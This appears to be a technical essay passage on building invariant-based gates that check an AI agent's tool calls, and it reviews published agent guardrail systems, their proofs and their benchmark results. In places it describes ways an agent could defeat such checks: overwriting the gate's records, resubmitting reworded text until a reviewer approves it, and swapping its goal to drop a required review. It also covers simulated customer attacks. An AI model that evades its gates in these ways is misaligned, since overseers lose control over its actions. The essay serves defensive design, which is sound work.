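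Outputs that are each acceptable can also be harmful together. Two anonymised tables of patients may each identify nobody, but someone who has both can match the rows and recover names. Blocking an output can cause harm too. If a medical assistant sends the correct dose of a drug and the approver blocks the next message, which warns against taking it with alcohol, the patient has accurate but unsafe advice.

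## Designing an invariant-based check for a software agent

To get a guarantee for a software agent, an engineer has to start from the harms and work towards the individual tool calls. The design takes eight steps:

1. Name the harms.
2. Choose state variables that decide whether each harm has happened.
3. Make every effect on those variables pass through the gate.
4. Keep the agent from writing the gate's records.
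5. Write a tool contract for each tool, stating what must hold before a call and what will hold after it.
6. Derive a guard for each tool. The guard is the condition under which the gate approves a call, and it should be the weakest one that keeps the invariant true.
7. Add the changes that the agent does not cause, and strengthen the invariant if they can break it.
8. Prove that every permitted step preserves the invariant.

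Assume that the gate handles one call at a time. (Parallel calls need extra care, because two payments checked against the same total can together exceed a limit.)

### An early version for business software

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a model that contains most of these steps. They argued that research on data security had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for correct records. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann summarise the model in nine rules in the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (edited by Stuart Katzke and Zella Ruthberg, 1989).

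The model separates trusted data, such as account balances, from untrusted input. A verification procedure first confirms that the trusted data are valid and match the real world. People may then change the data only by running approved programs, each of which must leave valid data valid. By induction, the data stay valid. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program that debits one account also credits another, and it makes both entries or neither.

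The remaining rules protect this induction. The programs must validate untrusted input or reject it. The system must authenticate its users and check that each has permission to run the program, and only a security officer may change these permissions. The system must also record every operation in a log that nobody can alter. Sensitive work must be divided between people so that, for example, whoever requests a purchase does not also authorise the payment.

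The computer can enforce four of the rules, but people have to certify the other five, for example by examining the programs. Certification is much harder than enforcement, so the model keeps it to a minimum.

An agent's tools take the place of Clark and Wilson's approved programs but, unlike those programs, usually do not preserve validity by themselves. A bank's payment interface, for example, may carry out any payment the account can cover, so the gate has to add the condition needed to preserve validity.

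### The harms and the variables that decide them

Suppose an office agent pays invoices, sends mail and deletes old backups of the company's database. The company sets these rules:

- No payment may exceed 50 euros, and payments from the account may not exceed 500 euros a day.
- Confidential data may go only to approved recipients.
- At least one verified copy of the database, from which staff could restore it, must remain.

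Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes how to collect such rules. The designer lists every policy rule, adds every statement of the form "this cannot happen unless …", and notes which parts of the state each one involves. To find gaps, a person then traces the main object through its lifecycle and checks at each change whether the rules block everything an expert would consider wrong.

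Doing this for an invoice shows that the company's rules allow the agent to pay the same invoice twice, or to pay a fraudster 50 euros ten times a day. The proof would still hold for these incomplete rules, because it shows only that the invariant stays true. For simplicity, suppose the company accepts a possible loss of 500 euros a day.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a design in which an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call. In their example, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every approved call could satisfy the contract while the resulting trip is useless. They suggest having a program search for outcomes that the rules allow and show them to the people who wrote the rules.

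The next step is to choose the variables. The limit of 50 needs none, because the amount is part of the call. For the other rules, the gate stores:

- S, the total of today's payments;
- a confidentiality label for each file and for the agent's context (the text the model has received in this session);
- the list of approved recipients and a log of sent messages;
- V, the set of verified copies that still exist.

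A variable may belong to a part of the business where the agent does not work. In an example from Sterling, two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars, of which one may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. If each agent's spending is checked separately, both payments can pass and bring the total to 105,000. S must therefore include payments by every agent that uses the budget.

Sterling's main case is less obvious. Arizona's public health programme covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients who have been abstinent for at least 90 days, and at most one every seven days for patients who tested positive within the past 30. Suppose a patient in the first group has a detailed test on 23 March, and a quick screening on 26 March detects opioids. The seven-day limit now applies, so a second detailed test that day is not covered. A billing agent without the screening result would wrongly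 approve it, even with a complete claim history.

### Closing the other routes

For each variable, the designer lists everything that could change it. The agent could spend money through the payment tool or through a browser with the company's card saved. It could disclose a file by mailing it, creating a sharing link or pasting its text into a web search. It could lose a backup by deleting it, closing the storage account or destroying the encryption key, which leaves the file in place but unreadable.

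The usual solution is to isolate the agent. It runs in a container with no network connection of its own, and the passwords are stored with the tools, so it can act only by asking the gate to make a call. Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the invariant.

A gate on tool calls does not cover the data sent to the agent's model. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives every file the agent reads. The designer must therefore treat that company as an approved recipient or run the model elsewhere.

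The agent must also be unable to write to the gate's records, because otherwise it could set S to 0 and exceed the daily limit. In Sterling's architecture, agents only propose changes, while one component reads the whole state, decides, and writes both the state and the log. The gate must also carry out exactly the call it checked, so that the agent cannot change the amount or the recipient after approval.

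When the gate records a payment also matters. Ciliberto and colleagues record a payment instruction before sending it, and keep the record if the bank doesn't answer. The bank may take the money as soon as the instruction arrives, so if the gate waited for confirmation before recording the payment, its total could be too low in the meantime. With the record written first, S is never below the amount actually spent, which is the same inequality the refund gate needed.

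### What the gate has to observe

*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, September 2026) gives an exact test of whether a gate has enough information. The test starts with a set C of states that the system must not leave. For a state x in C and a proposed call a, let R(x, a) be the set of responses that are possible in x and certain to lead back into C. A response may approve, refuse, delay or change the call.

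The gate doesn't receive x itself, only an observation y and the proposal a. Zhong and Zhu prove that a gate without further memory can keep the system in C if and only if the following holds for every y and a that can occur together:

*Some single response belongs to R(x, a) for every state x in C that produces the observation y and in which the agent could propose a.*

A gate must respond the same way to all states it cannot distinguish. If its response is unsafe in one of them, the system can leave C from that state. Conversely, suppose each pair of y and a has a response that is safe in all the matching states. Then, by induction, a gate that always chooses such a response keeps the system in C.

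By this test, a gate that receives only a backup's name must refuse every deletion, because the name doesn't show whether another verified copy exists. If the gate also receives V, it can approve a deletion that leaves another verified copy.

Sometimes no response is safe in every state that matches what the gate can observe. Suppose an agent proposes to shut down a server that may be overheating or may be in the middle of writing to a database. Refusing the shutdown destroys the hardware if the server is overheating, and approving it corrupts the data if the server is writing. If the gate can't distinguish these states, no rule for approving calls can guarantee safety. The gate needs a temperature reading or another response, such as finishing the write on a second server.

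Zhong and Zhu's criterion considers only states in which the agent could make the proposal, since the proposal itself can be evidence about the state. This restriction does not help when a guarantee must hold for every possible agent, because a hostile agent may propose anything at any time.

A further experiment tested the effect of withholding information from a gate. A language model had to complete a series of updates, each exactly once, through a runtime that chose where to send them. In each setting, the model's proposals stayed within the assumed range in 428 of 450 runs. With full information, the runtime completed and verified the task in all 428. When it could not tell which destination was correct, it completed none. When it received the same acknowledgement whether or not an update had taken effect, it completed 410 but could not certify any of them. No setting led to a safety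 violation, because waiting was always safe.

The office agent faces the same problem when a payment times out. The gate has already added the amount to S, so the daily limit is safe whether or not the payment went through. But the agent can't tell whether to try again, since if the first payment did go through, a second might pay the supplier twice. To make progress, it needs a tool that looks up the payment's status.

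### Contracts for the tools

| Call | Requires | Effect on the gate's records |
|---|---|---|
| pay(a) | a > 0 | S rises by a |
| read(f) | f exists | the context gets the label if f has it |
| write(f) | nothing | f gets the label if the context has it |
| send(m, r) | r is a valid address | the log adds message m, its label and recipient r |
| delete(b) | b exists | b leaves V if it was in V |

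A message has the label if the context or any attachment does. Reading and writing files inside the company harms nobody, but these calls need contracts because they change the labels the mail rule depends on. Requiring a to be positive also matters, because otherwise a "payment" of −200 could lower S and allow more real payments.

A contract has to cover failures as well as successes. *ToolGate* discards a tool's result if the result fails the contract's test. This works for a search, but a payment may have gone out even if its receipt is garbled, so its amount must stay in S.

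The check also has to cover what happens during a call. Suppose a "rotate" tool deletes the old backup and then makes a new one. A copy exists at the end if both steps succeed, but if the tool fails between them, the company has none. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require the invariant to hold throughout a call, not only when it finishes. The rotate tool can do this by making and verifying the new copy before it deletes the old one.

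### Deriving the guards

The method for deriving guards comes from *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975). The weakest precondition of a command for a condition I, written wp(command, I), is true in exactly those states from which the command is certain to finish with I true. If the command gives a variable a new value, the weakest precondition is I with the new value written in place of the variable.

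One of Dijkstra's examples is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. Part of its invariant is that x > 0 and y > 0. The command replaces x with x − y, so its weakest precondition for this part is x − y > 0 and y > 0. The invariant already includes y > 0, so the command's guard only has to test whether x > y.

For payments, the invariant includes S ≤ 500, and a call replaces S with S + a. The weakest precondition is therefore S + a ≤ 500. The parts of the invariant about mail and backups don't change, so they need no test. With the limit on single payments, the guard is

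0 < a ≤ 50 and S + a ≤ 500.

Suppose the agent has twelve invoices of 45 euros each, all within the limit of 50 euros per payment. After eleven payments, S is 495. The twelfth would raise S to 540, above the cap of 500, so the gate refuses it. The gate would still approve a payment of up to 5 euros.

If a call has several possible results, the condition must hold for all of them. Suppose the bank may charge a fee of up to 2 euros per payment and the daily limit includes fees. If the gate records the maximum fee for each payment, the condition becomes S + a + 2 ≤ 500. After ten payments of 45, S is 470, and the gate blocks the eleventh because it could bring the total to 517.

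For backups, the invariant says that V is not empty. Deleting b replaces V with V without b, so the guard is

some verified copy other than b remains.

Suppose V contains three copies, X, Y and Z. The agent proposes to delete Z, then Y, then X. The gate approves the first two deletions and refuses the third, although each command looks like routine cleanup.

Deriving the guard also prevents an easy mistake in writing it by hand, where a designer might only require at least two backup files in the folder. If one file is a verified copy and the other is corrupt, that check lets the agent delete the verified copy. The derived guard blocks this deletion but lets the agent delete the corrupt file, because that file was never in V.

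For mail, the invariant says that every labelled message in the log went to an approved recipient. Adding a message m to recipient r keeps this true if and only if

m has no label, or r is on the approved list.

Under these contracts, the guards block exactly the calls that could break the invariant, so they are the weakest guards that preserve it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a similar result for a partly hidden state. The weakest safe rule based on the visible information approves a call exactly when the call is safe in every state that fits that information.

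The designer still has to find an invariant that the system can always maintain, because a weakest precondition only gives the guard for an invariant already chosen. For the cart, the weakest guard for "the position is at most 10" is the naive check, which lets the cart reach a state where it is moving at full speed and no action is safe.

### Judging confidentiality in one place

The gate can test the payment guard by arithmetic, but no formula can tell it whether a text is confidential. A person or a model has to judge that. If the gate asked for a judgement before every message, the guarantee would depend on every answer. Labels can confine the judgement to a single call:

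- Every file starts with the label, and so does everything that arrives from outside.
- Once the agent reads something with the label, everything it then writes or sends has the label too.
- Only the call release(m) can remove a label. It passes the exact text m to a reviewer, and the gate stores the verdict.

The labels are deliberately conservative, so many labelled texts will be harmless, but every text that contains confidential data must have the label. This property is inductive as long as the reviewer makes no mistakes. It holds at the start because everything has the label. Suppose it holds now and the agent writes a text that contains confidential data. The data must have come from something the agent read. That source had the label, so the context has it, and the new text gets it too.

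In the earlier example of the leaked "meeting notes", the summary would have the label whatever its name or wording, so the gate would block any attempt to send it to an outsider and would not need to interpret the text.

Labels stop harmless messages, as does the rule against emailing outsiders after reading a confidential file, but with labels a release can let those messages through. The company can reduce the number of releases by having the reviewer clear public files in advance and by starting each task in a new session with an empty context.

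Storing the verdicts prevents the agent from repeating a request until it gets a favorable one. If a reviewer wrongly releases a text 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one wrong release in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, a hotel needs a rating of at least 7 and a model rates it 5. When the agent asks again, it receives the recorded 5.

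An agent could still change a few words and submit the result as a new text. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest limiting repeated attempts and testing the reviewer in advance on borderline and adversarial cases. A limit on attempts also helps bound the risk. If the agent may request five releases in a run and the reviewer errs on each with probability at most 1%, the chance of a wrong release is at most 5% by the union bound. The 1% figure must hold for texts the agent chooses, which may be harder to judge than a random sample.

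### Changes the agent did not cause

So far, only the agent's calls have changed the state. Suppose the company's storage system also runs a retention job that deletes each backup once it is 30 days old. The gate uses the guard derived above.

| Event | Verified copies left |
|---|---|
| Start: X is 29 days old, Y is 10 and Z is 2 | X, Y, Z |
| The agent deletes Z | X, Y |
| The agent deletes Y | X |
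| The retention job deletes X the next night | none |

The gate applied its guard correctly, and the agent took no action on the night the retention job deleted the last copy. The mistake is in the invariant, "V is not empty", which every approved call preserves but the retention job can violate. The weakest precondition for the job's deletion to preserve the invariant is that another copy remains, and the gate can't enforce this condition because the job doesn't pass through the gate.

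Requiring two copies also fails, because the job can reduce two copies to one and later delete that one. No fixed number is enough if the job can keep deleting copies and nothing makes new ones. The algorithm that computes shields would remove the state with no copies, then the states with one copy, then those with two, and so on until no states remained.

A better repair is to exempt a copy from the job. Suppose the storage system lets an administrator put a backup on hold, so that the retention job skips it. Let H be the set of verified copies on hold. The new invariant is that H is not empty. The job preserves it because it never deletes anything in H. The new guard for deletion is

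some copy in H other than b remains.

A tool that lifts holds needs the same guard. Someone must also put a copy on hold before the agent starts, or the start condition fails. If Z is on hold in the run above, the gate blocks its deletion. The agent can still delete Y, the retention job deletes X, and Z remains. The proof now depends on the retention job never deleting a copy on hold, so the job needs a contract just as the tools do.

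If the storage system has no holds, the company has to make new copies before the old ones expire. The gate then has to act on its own as well as refuse calls, because the last copy would otherwise disappear even if the agent did nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues use a control step that runs between the agent's calls. It waits if it is certain that waiting one more period is safe, and otherwise repairs the state or ends the run in an agreed way.

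For the backups, the control step would start a new copy early enough to finish and verify it before the last one expires. The designer has to allow time for failed attempts. If backups can fail any number of times in a row, no amount of time is enough, so a hold gives a stronger guarantee.

Other outside changes affect the example as well:

| Change | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight sets S back to 0 | a payment approved at 23:59 may leave the account the next day | count pending payments on both days |
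| Staff may spend up to 100 a day from the same account | total spending can reach 600 | lower the agent's daily limit to 400 |
| A recipient loses approval | earlier messages to that person now break the invariant | require approval only at the time of sending |
| A verified copy becomes corrupt | the copy is still in V but can no longer restore the database | hold copies on separate storage and repeat the restore test |

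The problems with approvals and corrupt copies arise because facts about the present can stop being true. Ciliberto and colleagues explain this with a hotel booking. After a cancellation, it is still true that the hotel confirmed a room, but not that the room is reserved. For mail, a fact about the past is enough, since no gate can recall a message. For backups, the company needs a copy that works now, so the designer has to assume a limit on how many copies can fail between tests.

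### Proving the inductive step

The invariant I now has these parts:

- Every payment was at most 50, and S is at most 500.
- Every labelled message went to someone who had approval at the time.
- Everything that contains confidential data has the label.
- At least one verified copy is on hold.

For each tool, the designer proves that if the invariant I and the guard hold before a call, then wp(call, I) holds, meaning the call is guaranteed to end with I true. For each outside change, the designer must prove that I still holds afterward, assuming only that I held before, because the gate cannot block the change.

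The proof may use only what the invariant I, the guard and the contracts state. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) gives a strict form of this instruction to language models that check loop invariants. They must reject an invariant as too weak if the argument needs any outside fact. Even if the retention job in the backup example has never deleted the last copy, the proof cannot rely on that unless the job's contract rules out such a deletion.

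Most of the individual proofs are short. A payment changes only S and the list of payments, so the parts about mail, labels and backups remain true. The payment guard ensures that a ≤ 50 and S + a ≤ 500, so the first part remains true as well. Reading and writing affect only labels, and deletion affects only backups. A short program or a solver can check all these cases.

When the company adds a tool, the designer has to check only that tool, but has to check it against every part of I. A tool called "free up disk space" might delete a held copy, and a calendar tool might send confidential text in an invitation. When the company adds a rule, the designer has to check every tool and every outside change against the new rule.

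Before the first call, the gate must check that the real world meets the start condition. It reads today's payments from the bank and confirms that every file has a label and that a held copy passes a restore test. Clark and Wilson's verification procedure serves this purpose. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise keep their system inactive until a control step has brought it into a state that satisfies the rules.

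The last condition is existence. Dijkstra points out that when no guard is true, an ordinary program has finished its work, but an operating system is in deadlock. The office agent can always do nothing, which is safe because every outside change preserves I. Neutral refusal therefore follows from the proofs about outside changes and need not be assumed for the harms that I covers. The proofs don't cover harms that I leaves out, such as a supplier cutting off the company's internet connection because the twelfth invoice went unpaid.

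## What existing agent gates prove and what they measured

Several published systems implement parts of the office agent's design. Five of them come with an argument that their checks keep an agent within its rules for a whole run. These five track different kinds of state and make different assumptions about the tools and the outside world. Some of the papers also report how many tasks the agent still completed with the checks in place.

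### What each gate tracks

*ToolGate* keeps a table of facts the agent has established, such as the city a user asked about and the temperature there. A tool's result enters the table only if it passes a test in the tool's contract. Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, keeps one record of the whole domain and shows each agent only the part its job requires.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which stores the history of tool calls with their arguments and outputs. One of its rules lets a shop's customer service agent look up an order only after it has called the tool that finds a user by email, and only if that user owns the order. The second condition matters because language models sometimes invent identifiers. In *ToolGate*'s tests, 8.4% of all proposed calls contained an invented value or entity. A gate that only checked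 that the agent had supplied a user ID would let an invented one through.

The history of calls is not always enough. The shop allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card, and the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid. Agent-C therefore also queries the order database before each refund. (By Zhong and Zhu's criterion, a gate without this fact would have to refuse every refund that doesn't go to a gift card.)

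*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) records which earlier outputs each value came from. Its airline rules can then require a refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, so the model cannot make up a number.

Agents on long tasks also set their own subgoals, and a new subgoal can change what the agent is trying to do. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gate that keeps a graph of the agent's goals and rejects a new goal if it allows any sequence of actions that its parent goal rules out. In the paper's example, an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment may select an unreviewed version of the software and may direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but it may do both only if it records a review in between. After selecting the unreviewed version, the agent replaces its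 goal with "production responds", which drops the review requirement. The gate rejects the new goal at once, before the agent tries to redirect any traffic.

CaMeL is the best-known system for tracking where data may go. Zhu and Wang say it separates trusted control flow from untrusted data and uses capabilities, a form of permission, to limit how information moves through tools. Like the office agent's labels, this is meant to stop a hostile email from choosing the agent's next call. A related system, CaMeLoT, turns the agent's plan into a finite-state model and checks rules about the order of events before the plan runs. Limits on data flow do not replace the other state variables, because an agent that uses only trusted data can still exceed a daily spending limit.

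### Where the proofs get preservation

*ToolGate*'s soundness theorem states that, for any invariant the designer chooses, if the first state satisfies the invariant and all the tool contracts are sound, then every later state satisfies it too. A contract is sound if the updated state is "well-typed and consistent" whenever the contract's precondition holds and the tool's result passes the contract's test.

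These premises do not guarantee that the invariant holds. The refund gate's invariant is that the total refunded, r, is at most 100 euros. Suppose the contract for refunds requires that the customer exists and that the tool returns a receipt with a positive amount, which the update adds to r. If r is 60 and the agent refunds another 60, the customer exists, the receipt is in order and the new state is well-formed. But r is now 120, which violates the invariant even though the contract is sound in the paper's sense.

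The proof sketch avoids this problem because its rule for single calls includes a separate premise that if the invariant holds before the update, it also holds afterward. Somebody has to prove this preservation premise for each tool. One could instead read "consistent" as including the chosen invariant. Then proving a contract sound would already prove preservation, and the theorem would add only the induction.

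The theorem also concludes that every step is "safe". The paper defines a safe step as one where, if the precondition held and the gate accepted the result, the result passed its test and the gate updated the state accordingly. The gate accepts only results that pass the test, so every step is safe by definition, whatever the tools do.

The induction in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* has a similar weakness. It treats every step as either a secure transition or a block, which leaves out the case where the gate approves an unsafe call. Safety then follows immediately, but the hard part is to show that the gate never classifies an unsafe call as secure.

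Sterling tests the invariants at run time instead of proving that actions preserve them. For each proposed change, a central component computes the resulting record, evaluates every invariant on it, and commits the change only if all of them hold. Theorem 1 states that every reachable state then satisfies the invariants, whatever the agents propose. This holds even if the function that computes the new record has a bug, because the component tests whatever that function returns. For rules that a program can evaluate quickly, this test is probably easier to get right than a separate guard for each tool.

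The test checks only one step ahead, though, so like a derived guard, it does not help a designer who has chosen the wrong invariant. In Sterling's model, the component can always reject a proposal and leave the record unchanged, but rejecting it may still affect the world that the record describes.

Zhu and Wang prove that their gate keeps the agent within the permitted sequences of actions and out of the forbidden states. The proof has eight assumptions, including these:

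- Every protected action passes through the gate, which carries out exactly the action it checked.
- The model includes every result that an action can have.
- The list of ways in which each goal might continue is complete.
- The checker is sound.
- No other event can come between a check and the update that depends on it.

They call the theorem conditional and say it does not show that a particular implementation satisfies its assumptions. They also prove that, for small finite models, an algorithm can check exactly by listing every possible continuation. The lists grow fast when subgoals may run in any order. Two subgoals of five different steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and two of six steps in 924. The published implementation stores at most 256 continuations per goal, so it can combine the five-step pair but not the six-step pair.

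### Rules about what must happen later

Agent-C's language includes rules such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". Ray's theorem shows that a gate cannot enforce such a rule by refusing calls, because the agent may never make the required call. Kamath and colleagues therefore require only that at least one continuation of the history would satisfy all the rules. Before releasing a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and uses an automated solver to check whether such a continuation exists. If the solver finds none or times out, the gate withholds the call. Every released call therefore preserves the property that a compliant continuation exists.

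This resembles a shield's winning region, but a shield accounts for every response the environment might give, whereas Agent-C's solver chooses the environment's future responses as well as the agent's future calls.

The web shop that has to replace a password shows why this matters. Suppose there are two rules:

- After cancelling the old password, the agent must install the new one.
- Before installing a password, the agent must have a manager's approval.

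The agent proposes to cancel the old password. The solver finds a continuation in which the manager approves, so the gate allows the call. The manager then refuses. The history still complies, because the manager might agree if asked again, but the shop can no longer take payments. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about whole runs covers only those that end normally, so it excludes a run that stops with an unmet obligation, which ends in an error state. A better rule would require the manager's approval before the cancellation, and any gate can enforce it.

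He and colleagues look for such problems before the agent makes any call. In their system, Soteria, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart. Each arrow is a tool call or a decision, and may have a condition attached. A program verifier then works through the flowchart, keeping track of what must be true at each point, and checks three things:

1. Every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition.
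2. Wherever the plan branches, the conditions on the branches cover every case.
3. Every path through the plan obeys the rules.

In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it no more than 24 hours ago. Otherwise, the plan refuses. These two branches cover every case, so the plan passes the second check. But the airline also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. The plan omits this step, so it fails the third check and the model has to repair it.

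The second check applies the existence condition to a plan. It would have exposed the web shop's problem, because a plan that asks for approval needs a branch for a refusal. If the rule about installing a new password must also hold at the end of that branch, the verifier rejects any plan that cancels the old password first.

However, the agent receives the remaining steps only as guidance and does not have to follow them. A monitor checks each call against the rules. Once the agent leaves the plan, the monitor can still block violations, but the plan's proof no longer shows that a permitted action remains. The monitor also matters when the model fails to produce a fully verified plan within eight retries, because Soteria then uses the best partly verified one. For high-stakes work, Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan.

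### What the proofs leave to the implementation

| System | What the argument covers | What it leaves to the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolGate* | updates to the table of facts | preservation for each tool, and the effects of calls whose results fail the test |
| Sterling | every change the central component commits | keeping the record true to the world |
| Kamath and colleagues | every released call, and runs that end normally | correct answers from databases that no other process changes |
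| Zhu and Wang | every action that passes through the gate | a complete model, a sound checker and uninterrupted updates |
| He and colleagues | calls the monitor allows, and runs that follow a verified plan | contracts that describe the tools correctly |

When a tool's result fails its test, *ToolGate* tries another tool. In an example from the paper, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so ToolGate queries a second service. If the tools make payments, the second tool may repeat a payment that the first has already made. The table of facts then shows one payment although two were made, and the theorem about the table still holds.

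The published algorithm also tests a tool's precondition before generating the call's arguments. A precondition can therefore refer to the current state but not to the amount the agent is about to pay, and the office agent's guard S + a ≤ 500 needs both. The software may check arguments even though the algorithm doesn't show it, since the paper counts invented argument values among the errors that preconditions caught.

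In Sterling's model, the record changes only when the central component commits a proposal. Events outside the system have to enter the record in the same way, which can leave the record wrong. Suppose an invariant requires at least one verified backup, and the company's retention job deletes the last one. An agent notices and proposes to record the loss. The new record would violate the invariant, so the component rejects the proposal and keeps the old record. Every recorded state still satisfies the invariant, as the theorem guarantees, but the record now shows a backup that no longer exists.

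A designer can avoid this by having the invariant pass such proposals to a human, who may commit a record that violates the rules. Sterling's extended theorem then covers the run only if every human decision also preserves the invariants. Separating facts from permissions would be cleaner, so that the gate always accepts new facts about the world and applies the rules only to actions it can still prevent.

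Kamath and colleagues assume that no process outside the agent's runtime changes the tools' state. But in a real shop, an employee might reassign an order just after the gate has checked who owns it. Zhu and Wang handle outside changes more carefully. Their gate stores version numbers for the policy and for the facts each approval depends on. When one of these changes, the gate suspends the run, and earlier approvals lapse until it rechecks them. This works if every relevant change reaches the gate before the next protected action. The gate cannot prevent the outside change itself, which may already have done the harm.

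After a tool call has taken effect, Soteria also checks the result against the tool's contract. If the result violates the contract, Soteria aborts the run, because a wrong contract undermines the verification of every plan that relied on it.

### Safe sets learned from data

All these systems need someone to write down the rules, though a language model may draft them. Two attempts to apply control theory to language models, from October 2025 and February 2026, instead learn the safe set from data. This is attractive for harms that are hard to define, such as abusive or manipulative text.

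Suppose a program learns a function h from labelled examples, so that h is usually non-negative for acceptable states and negative for harmful ones. A filter can then permit only steps that satisfy the discrete-time barrier condition, h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now). If the run starts with h ≥ 0 and a permitted step always exists, induction shows that h stays non-negative throughout the run, however badly the program learned h.

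Exclusion requires that every state with h ≥ 0 is harmless, but labelled examples support only an estimate of how often this is true. Existence is also uncertain unless a fallback, such as declining to answer, always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee is therefore only that the system stays in the region the learned function accepts, and the safety of that region is estimated statistically.

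The filter can also make that estimate too optimistic. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are harmful, and h wrongly accepts one harmful draft in 20. If the filter discards every draft h rejects, the harmful drafts it lets through make up 0.5% of all drafts. Suppose the filter instead changes each rejected draft just enough for h to accept it. If one in ten of the harmful drafts changed this way is still harmful, they add another 0.95%, almost tripling the total. h has the same error rate on the original drafts in both cases, but the second filter produces new texts close to the boundary, where h is likely to be least reliable. A fair test therefore has to use the filter's own output.

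Baheri and Wei's certificate relies less on data, because an engineer, not a learned function, defines which states are harmful.

### Safety and usefulness together

An agent can still complete few tasks safely when a gate blocks most violations. In the March 2026 "verifier tax" study, checks intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but agents safely completed less than 5% of tasks in most settings.

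Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern when a language model called DynaGuard judged each call made by an agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, in a simulated shop. Without a guard, the agent broke no rules in 37.7% of runs and completed 25.5% of tasks without a violation. With DynaGuard, it broke no rules in 77.1% of runs but completed only 9.6% of tasks without a violation. With Agent-C, it broke no rules in any run and completed 53.3% of tasks.

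Kamath et al. and He et al. both count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The table compares agents with and without their gates. Most of the tests simulate customer service for an airline or a shop, and Toolathlon has long tasks with files and documents. Every run with a gate complied with the rules.

| Agent and test | Compliant runs without a gate | Safe success without a gate | Safe success with the gate | Source |
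|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | Kamath and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | Kamath and colleagues |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | Kamath and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 64.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | He and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | He and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 87.7% | 46.5% | 90.4% | He and colleagues |
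| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 55.8% | 11.6% | 18.6% | He and colleagues |

These results show that a strict gate need not make an agent less useful. One reason is that when Agent-C rejects a call, it has the model generate a different one. With open-weight models, it can discard only the rejected part and continue from there. A small Qwen model safely completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with this method, compared with 36.5% when it had to regenerate the whole call.

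He and colleagues' larger gains cannot come from blocking alone. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of the shop tasks, even counting those it completed with violations, so removing every violation would not have raised its success to 90.4%. Soteria also gives the agent a plan, built from a library of standard procedures for the domain. He and colleagues measured each part's contribution by adding the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks.

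| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plan and verifier | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plan, verifier and library | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| All of these and the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plans hardly reduced violations, although 65 of 68 plans passed the verifier in a related test with GPT-5.4-mini. The agents often departed from the verified plans. The monitor eliminated the violations, so the guarantee for these runs depends on checking each step. The plans helped the agents finish their work.

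Perfect compliance means that the agents broke none of the written rules, but it is little evidence that those rules were complete. He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark on their 24 to 41 formulas, which a language model first drafted. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones. That was sensible, but a company deploying such a gate would not have those corrections from the start.

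Kamath and colleagues also tested attacks, in which a simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 5 of 17 scenarios (29.4%) without the gate and in none with it. Zero out of 17 is weak evidence by itself, because it is consistent with a true rate of up to 16% at 95% confidence. The proof is a much better reason to expect no violations, as long as the rules cover the attack and the database's answers are correct.

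Gates can also reduce task completion and increase cost and running time, which safe success does not measure. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a gate and 18.6% with Soteria, regardless of violations. For the same model, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from 32 to 80 cents because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it reduced the cost from 97 to 43 cents. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for a task from 333 to 480 seconds.

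The other three papers provide less evidence about safety in use. *ToolGate* measured task success but not harm. With GPT-5.2, average success on three groups of tasks was 57.0% with contracts and 37.6% without them. Testing the tools' results helped more than testing preconditions, partly because many tools report success but return nothing. These findings support using contracts to make agents more reliable, and they don't depend on the theorem. Sterling provides working code for medical billing and for disclosing security flaws, and relies on proofs instead of experiments.

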